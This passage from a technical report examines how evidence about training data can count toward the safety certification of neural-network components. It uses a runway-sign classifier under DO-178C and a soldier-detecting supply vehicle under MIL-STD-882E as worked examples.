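Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.32 from the overlaps they observed on FlightGear test images. They fitted a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. They correctly give its mean as 0.66, but the standard deviation they give, 0.54, is impossible because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The parameters give 0.15. On the fitted curve, about 2 per cent of overlaps fall below 0.32, which is consistent with the team's aim of keeping the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold of about 0.39 would also have met that aim, leaving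 aside disagreements over the type of sign.

The threshold comes from how often the system should give an answer. A safety reviewer would rather know how often the monitor lets a wrong answer through, but the paper doesn't report that rate. The team ran both networks on the same test images, so it could have counted the images on which both were wrong.

The two networks can also both miss the same object. If only one detects a holding-position sign, the monitor presumably treats this as disagreement and marks the output invalid, which at least alerts the aircraft to a problem. If both miss the sign, the monitor has no detections to compare. Requiring agreement between networks is sensible when a false output is the main danger. For the supply vehicle, missing a soldier is worse than a false detection, so the braking code should act when either network detects one, even though this causes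 more unnecessary stops.

The accuracy result has the same limitation. The second network reached an average precision of 100 per cent on its test set at a strict confidence setting. That is a good result for the signs it reported, but the paper gives no figure for recall, the share of real signs that the network found.

### Twenty-three objectives

Dmitriev and colleagues then examined 23 objectives from DO-178C and its supplement for model-based development that apply at Level C but not at Level D. The team left out planning, quality assurance, configuration management and source code, where it considered existing practice good enough. It reports that it met 14 objectives directly, covered four by work on the models instead of the final code, and justified five by the architecture.

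| Evidence | Objectives | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review of written requirements, including the dataset requirements | 3 | High-level requirements are verifiable, follow standards and contain accurate algorithms |
| Coverage of the data requirements by the test data | 1 | The test cases for the models are correct |
| Tests of the trained networks | 5 | The design complies with the high-level requirements, and is accurate and consistent |
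| Peer review of the networks and their tests | 4 | The design follows standards; test procedures and results are correct |
| Classing the trained networks as the design | 1 | Low-level requirements exist |
| Tests and reviews of the models, in place of the final code | 4 | The final code complies with the design and is robust; its tests are correct |
| Two networks and a monitor | 5 | Listed below |

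Evidence about data accounts for the first two rows, or four of the 23 objectives, while tests and reviews of the finished networks account for 13. This is the clearest available measurement of how much data evidence achieved against an existing standard, and the result is modest given the work that went into the study's datasets.

These are the five objectives that the team assigned to the architecture:

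- Developers identify derived low-level requirements, meaning those that go beyond the requirements above them, and report them to the safety assessment.
- Low-level requirements trace to high-level requirements.
- Tests cover the low-level requirements.
- Tests cover the structure of the software, measured by statement coverage.
- Tests cover data coupling and control coupling, which is how parts of the software exchange data and affect each other's execution.

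The paper's analysis relies on the architecture for only the first four objectives. For the fifth, coupling, it notes that traditional methods would work and that source-code checks were outside the study. The fifth objective is therefore unfinished work on conventional code, which a program could complete.

The other four come down to the fact that nobody can read the weights, which is also what started the search for a substitute. Derived requirements are the clearest example. If a network learns to rely on trucks to detect soldiers, it has in effect gained a requirement that nobody wrote or passed to the safety assessment. Tagging 552 images by weather and time of day doesn't reveal such a requirement.

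The architecture makes these four objectives unnecessary instead of meeting them. The team argues that if two independent networks check each other, each can be developed to Level D, where the four objectives don't apply, while the whole system stays at Level C. Aviation has long accepted arguments of this kind for conventional redundant systems. How well the argument applies to the networks depends on whether they fail independently.

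The study has good grounds for expecting some independence, because the networks differ in almost everything that usually causes shared errors. Using separate datasets protects against mistakes in collecting the images, but not against mistakes in the requirements that both datasets follow. For example, neither dataset has to include signs at night, so both networks could fail there together and the monitor would detect no disagreement.

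It is also uncertain whether a regulator would accept the lower level. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a reduction just because an ML component is part of a larger system. The runway sign study offers a better reason, redundancy with a monitor, but an applicant would have to persuade EASA that this justifies a lower level for neural networks.

### Real images and higher levels

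Every image in the study came from a simulator. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that X-Plane produces photo-realistic scenery and that pilots train on it. But a pilot can learn from a scene that looks generally right, while a network may depend on details of texture or blur that a pilot would never notice. The team reports no comparison between simulated and real signs. The second network's results are mildly encouraging, because it learned from X-Plane images and its boxes still overlapped reasonably well with the first network's on FlightGear images. That shows transfer from one simulator to another, but does not show that the network would work at a real airport in the rain.

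Avionics News (2023) reported that the Swiss company Daedalean had gathered 1.2 million images from 500 hours of real flight video for its vision systems. In one set of test flights, its system spotted a runway from almost 3 nautical miles away, though that runway was not in the training set. The images are less varied than their number suggests, because 500 hours of video yields 1.2 million images only by taking one every 1.5 seconds, and neighbouring images from an aircraft on approach look much alike. Coverage would depend more on how many runways, seasons and kinds of weather the video includes. The article describes data collection and flight tests, and doesn't list certification objectives that could be compared with the 23.

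Work on more critical systems has progressed less. Dmitriev and colleagues planned to study a third version of their classifier, for aircraft that taxi themselves, which would need Level A or B depending on the aircraft. No such study appears to have followed. Agreed guidance for these levels does not exist yet, since the first edition of ED-324 will go no higher than Level C. The American research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviewed the available verification and validation methods and still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

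## What credit data evidence can earn in defence safety reviews

American defence programs have no learning-assurance objectives like EASA's, but MIL-STD-882E sets default risk levels for software whose safety tasks are unspecified or incomplete. These defaults apply to neural networks because nobody can analyse a network's weights as code. The program must record the software's contribution to system risk as High for software criticality index (SwCI) 1, Serious for SwCI 2, Medium for SwCI 3 and Low for SwCI 4.

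The program manager then has to decide whether to pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that somebody can accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the system may not expose anyone to a known risk until the appropriate authority has accepted it. The standard doesn't name this authority but refers to a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02. For High and Serious risks, a user representative at an equivalent level must formally agree first.

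The supply vehicle could therefore enter service at SwCI 1 without code analysis of the weights, provided those with the authority to accept a High risk do so. The program could also try to avoid the High rating by getting data tasks accepted as code analysis or by redesigning the vehicle to rely less on the camera component.

### Counting data tasks as code analysis

Programs must use the standard's software tables unless they get formal approval for tailored alternatives under their service's policy. The supply vehicle's program could propose a table that replaces code analysis of the weights with a traced and audited dataset. The inference code and the braking code would still need ordinary code analysis. If the service approved the table, the program could complete every SwCI 1 task, and the default High rating would not apply.

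This has some appeal because it gives reviewers a task they can finish and check, but it hides a gap. The dataset could meet all eight of its requirements while the network missed soldiers in an unfamiliar uniform. Under the default rule, a senior official would learn that nobody had been able to look for such behaviour in the weights, whereas with the tailored table the official would see a complete set of tasks.

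After completing the tasks, the program must still feed the results into its risk assessment, so completion alone does not make the risk low. But full equivalence gives data evidence more credit than it has received elsewhere. In the runway sign study, data evidence accounted for only four of 23 certification objectives.

### Partial credit and an accepted risk

The program could instead complete every task that can be applied to an ML component, add the data evidence, and record that nobody has analysed the weights as code. The standard has no intermediate rating for this, so a program with an excellent dataset gets the same default High rating as one that never checked its data. Any credit for the data evidence has to come from the people who decide whether to accept the risk.

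Reviewers should know that evidence about training data leaves out many causes of failure. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) reproduces a list of 31 root causes of failure in AI systems. Seven are faults in the training data, and four are faults in how developers collected or validated data. The other 20 include badly fitted models, corrupted inputs in the field, operators who trust the system too much, and attacks. Even perfect development data would not address those 20, though the list doesn't show how often each cause occurs.

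Test results that only just meet P1 would not show the risk to be lower than the default. The standard's ordinary risk matrix combines severity with probability. It rates a catastrophic mishap as a High risk if it is likely to happen at some time in the life of the item, and as Serious only if it is "unlikely, but possible". At the limit set by P1, the vehicle misses one soldier in 1,000, or about seven a year if it meets 20 soldiers a day, so the risk is clearly High.

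Suppose the vehicle serves for ten years and the program takes "unlikely" to mean a 10 per cent chance of at least one miss in that time. The vehicle would meet 73,000 soldiers, so its miss rate would have to be below about one in 690,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.1 million approaches without a miss. At ten minutes each, these approaches would keep one test track busy day and night for 40 years. If nine out of ten missed soldiers got out of the way in time, the program would still need over 200,000 approaches.

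A narrower, more realistic request would be for a six-month daylight trial on two tracks, with one approved set of weights. The standard allows separate risk acceptances for separate events, such as a test, a demonstration or fielding, each tied to a specified configuration of hardware and software. The data evidence would directly support the trial request by showing that the verification data came from similar tracks in similar light. Retraining would produce new weights and therefore a new configuration, so the program would have to go back to the authority.

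### Lowering the criticality of the component

Nagy and Miller consider code checks impractical for ML functions, so they prefer that designers change the system by adding human involvement until the function is no longer critical enough to need a code check.

In Nagy and Miller's method, interdependence analysis, analysts break an operation into tasks and identify who can perform each one. They colour each performer green for reliable, yellow for less than perfectly reliable, orange for some ability but not enough, and red for none. They then check whether the human can observe the machine, predict what it will do and direct it. In the example, robots deliver packages, and an operator can take manual control, check the recipient by eye, abort the delivery or replace an ML function with a conventional one. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colours are subjective.

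Adding a human does not always remove the code check, however. For a catastrophic mishap, a semi-autonomous function is still SwCI 1.

| Design of the supply vehicle | SwCI | Required analysis that the weights obstruct | Default risk if it stays undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera component alone controls braking | 1 | Design and code | High |
| A bumper radar, or an operator with time to react, can also stop the vehicle | 1 | Design and code | High |
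| The vehicle waits for an operator's command, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | Design | Serious |

Even the last design might not be enough, because SwCI 2 still requires design analysis, and reviewers may doubt that anyone can analyse the design of a trained network. If they do, the program has only reduced the risk from High to Serious, and the users' representative must still agree to it.

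The operator also has to be able to catch a soldier the component misses. If the vehicle asks for help only when the component detects something, the operator won't be alerted in that case. The operator could instead watch the video all the time. If the operator and the video link together need 2.5 seconds to react, the vehicle needs about 31 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, but only 13 from 4 metres per second. Slowing the vehicle therefore makes the operator a much more useful safeguard, at least while the operator is paying attention. An analyst might fairly change the operator's colour from yellow to orange once the operator has been watching empty track for hours.

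Redesign is probably the best use of the program's money for preventing deaths, because it protects soldiers even if nobody understands the network. The program still needs the data evidence, because the operator and the safeguards must cover the conditions in which the component is weak, and nobody can identify those conditions without good test data.

### Nagy's fourteen tasks

The most detailed American attempt to write rigor tasks for AI functions came from the Navy project that produced TSAT and StAR-n. Nagy's slides, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022), list fourteen tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and test and evaluation. The first nine go into an AI Development Plan, which a contractor would deliver under the contract. Nagy's paper of the same title (2022) divides the plan into five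 documents.

| Tasks | Subject | Document in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Whether the function counts as AI, why conventional methods won't do, and why it needs its level of autonomy | AI justification report |
| 4 | Questions about the training data, the mission and human oversight | Best practices report |
| 5–7 | TSAT, StAR-n and questions about how the data was produced | Measurement report |
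| 8 | Test data set aside before any developer uses it | Test and evaluation readiness report |
| 9 | Planned and actual figures for each class, including cases with missing inputs | Missing and sparse class tables |
| 10–12 | Counts of right and wrong answers, detection against false alarms, and how well the model fits | None |
| 13–14 | Subsystem hazard analysis and questions about the algorithm | None |

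Most of task 4 and all of tasks 5 to 9 concern data. The plan leaves out tasks 10 to 12, which measure the trained model. Task 9 partly makes up for this because its tables compare expected success rates with actual ones. A contract for the supply vehicle should still explicitly require the counts of missed soldiers and false detections.

The scheme has five levels of confidence, and a program does less work at each lower level. Level 2 drops the coding stage, much as SwCI 2 drops code analysis. At Level 1, three of the six tasks in the coding stage are TSAT, StAR-n and the questions about data production. This comes close to making data evidence a formal substitute for code evidence.

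Dropping the coding stage at Levels 2 to 4 would leave a program with StAR-n targets but no scheduled step for checking the data against them. According to Nagy, engineers set the targets during the requirements stage and calculate the actual ratios during the code review, once the training set exists. Moving the calculation to the testing stage would fix this.

Much of the plan consists of questions, including whether an independent outside source will review the training, validation and test data, and why or why not. A contractor could answer "no, for reasons of cost" and still have delivered the plan. If the government wants an independent review, the contract has to require one.

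The plan's best safeguard is probably its rule that test data must be chosen at random before any developer sees it. For video, whole drives should be chosen at random. If real recordings are scarce, Nagy suggests keeping possibly all of them for testing. The justification report also includes a sensible check on whether the training set contains every case that can occur. If it does, Nagy advises writing conventional code.

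In the 2021 paper, Nagy wanted the data measurements to count as "objective quality evidence", which safety engineers submit to the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. Nagy also warned that the board and similar authorities lacked adequate guidance and tools for assessing AI. Both papers state that their views are not official policy, so contractors have to perform these tasks only if a contract includes them.

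### Army armaments and aviation

The Army decides whether equipment may go to soldiers through a process called materiel release, which requires evidence that a system is safe, suitable and supportable. A review board examines this evidence and determines whether the risk of fielding the system is acceptable, according to slides by Werner and colleagues (2025) from the Army's armaments centre. They single out the data used in development as critical to safety and want evidence that it is "appropriate, sufficient, extensive, and understood". For managing such data, they point to British guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which has an appendix on machine learning.

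Schumeg, a co-author of that work, goes further in a set of slides, calling for a dataset to be complete and certified before anyone trains a model on it. This would stop a program from training on whatever images it happened to have. But fully judging a dataset requires considering how the trained model performs, so a certificate issued before training can only be provisional. If the supply vehicle's developers found after training that the network missed kneeling soldiers at dusk, they would need to add images and have the new release certified.

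The Army project also developed evidence about the model, including a safety score that weights each kind of outcome by how serious its consequences are. Suppose two versions of the camera component each make ten errors on 1,000 images, so both are 99 per cent accurate. One misses nine soldiers and brakes once when nobody is there, while the other misses one soldier and brakes nine times when nobody is there. If a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a needless stop, the first version's errors total 901 and the second's total 109, a difference that an ordinary accuracy figure doesn't show.

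The project's contractors also searched for inputs that made a trained model fail. In a driving simulation, a network controlled a car that followed another car. The search found manoeuvres by the leading car that made the following car collide with it or leave the road.

Army aviation has concentrated on hazard analysis. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* presents proposals from the safety office of the Aviation and Missile Command. The slides list seven safety concerns across the life of an AI system, including defining the safety data, identifying its hazards, whether the training requirements cover safety, and whether the training and testing models are independent. The office has begun to update its software safety regulation so that the rules for severity, degree of control and level of rigor take account of AI. A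 tailored table could first gain approval in a regulation of this kind.

Mutuel recommends supplementing existing methods with system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for control actions that are unsafe in context. A controller can fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop acting too soon. For the supply vehicle, P1 and P2 address missed, late and needless braking, but no requirement addresses releasing the brakes too soon. Suppose a soldier stands 5 metres in front of the stopped vehicle and then crouches. If the component stops detecting the soldier, the vehicle moves off. P1 requires only detection before 20 metres, so the training data may contain few people this close. The analysis exposes a gap in the dataset requirements that a coverage score would not reveal.

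The slides describe the method as an avenue and not a complete solution. They don't specify how much data evidence is enough or what it could replace.

### The revision of MIL-STD-882E

A new edition of the standard could answer that question. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a January 2021 draft of edition F. The draft's cover letter called the current guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included some safety tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and index, the counterparts of the existing software tables, were unfinished.

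By August 2023, the possible additions included rigor tasks for AI and a safety data management plan. Green also lists analyses that data assurance might require, such as a data hazard assessment and a failure modes analysis for data. These would at least give safety engineers a recognised place to record a missing condition or a bad labelling rule.

The working group responsible for the standard is not committed to producing a new edition. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explain that it could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it in favour of a non-government one, or combining the two. The only change to the standard by then, issued in September 2023, concerned civilian harm.

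As of early October 2026, the Department of Defense does not appear to have published edition F. A Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still cites edition E, and in August the reference site AcqNotes still listed the September 2023 version as the standard. According to Green, edition E has no guidance on AI or machine learning. A program seeking credit for data evidence therefore has to negotiate it case by case.

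### Who can judge the evidence

Those negotiations require reviewers who understand both weapon safety and machine learning, and there are not enough of them. Green lists the safety workforce's lack of understanding of AI as a problem, and Mutuel warns that the Army is losing institutional knowledge. At a National Academies workshop, an Air Force test official said industry pays people with this expertise more than he can, and suggested recruiting through internships. Reviewers also lack a common vocabulary. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reported that current rules have no standard terms for testing AI, and often no terms at all.

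Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Nagy points out that defence developers work in isolation, even from other classified projects, which limits outside oversight. The supply vehicle's images and position records could reveal when and where soldiers patrol, so the program could not simply send them to a university for review.

A partial solution is to divide the work. Outside specialists can review the dataset requirements, the labelling instructions and the scripts, using harmless sample images. Cleared reviewers who do not work for the program can then run the scripts on the real data and audit the labels. This needs far fewer cleared specialists, though somebody with clearance still has to look at the images and recognise bad labels.

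Programs also have a financial reason to prefer data paperwork. Once a program has collected its images, a script can count them by light and visibility overnight. Staging 3,000 approaches at ten minutes each takes 500 hours and requires vehicles, soldiers and a track. The program manager, who answers for cost and schedule, makes the first decision about whether to pay for missing safety tasks. Nagy also cites pressure for "speed to the fleet". None of this proves that a board has accepted weak evidence to save money, but it is a good reason to have someone outside the program make the decision.

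Requiring the users' representative to agree to High and Serious risks helps, because that person represents the people in front of the vehicle. The safeguard works only if the program records the risk as High. Counting data tasks as code analysis would remove that record, making it the easiest option for the program but the worst for users.

### The demand for proof of performance

A commander might reasonably object that datasets are the wrong focus, because soldiers need to know whether the vehicle will stop for them, and good documentation of a dataset isn't evidence of that. According to the National Academies, Air Force evaluators already compare actual performance with expected performance, using thresholds in a test plan. Experience with AI also supports the objection. In GovCIO Media's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development*, an official named Clark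 warns that systems trained on clean laboratory data often work badly once deployed, because real data is messy and keeps changing.

Nagy disagrees, arguing that tests of the output might give insights but "direct measurements of inputs will provide facts". Those facts are only about the inputs. The network may still miss a prone soldier even if the count of prone soldiers in its training data is exactly right. The commander is right to give more weight to a test of the finished system when judging whether the vehicle will stop.

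A demonstration can persuade a commander before it proves much. If the vehicle stops correctly in 50 staged approaches, its miss rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 20 soldiers approaching it each day, that could mean an average of more than one miss a day. If all 50 approaches took place at noon on dry gravel, that limit applies only to those conditions. Before signing for the risk, the users' representative should ask for the number of approaches and the record of conditions along with the video.
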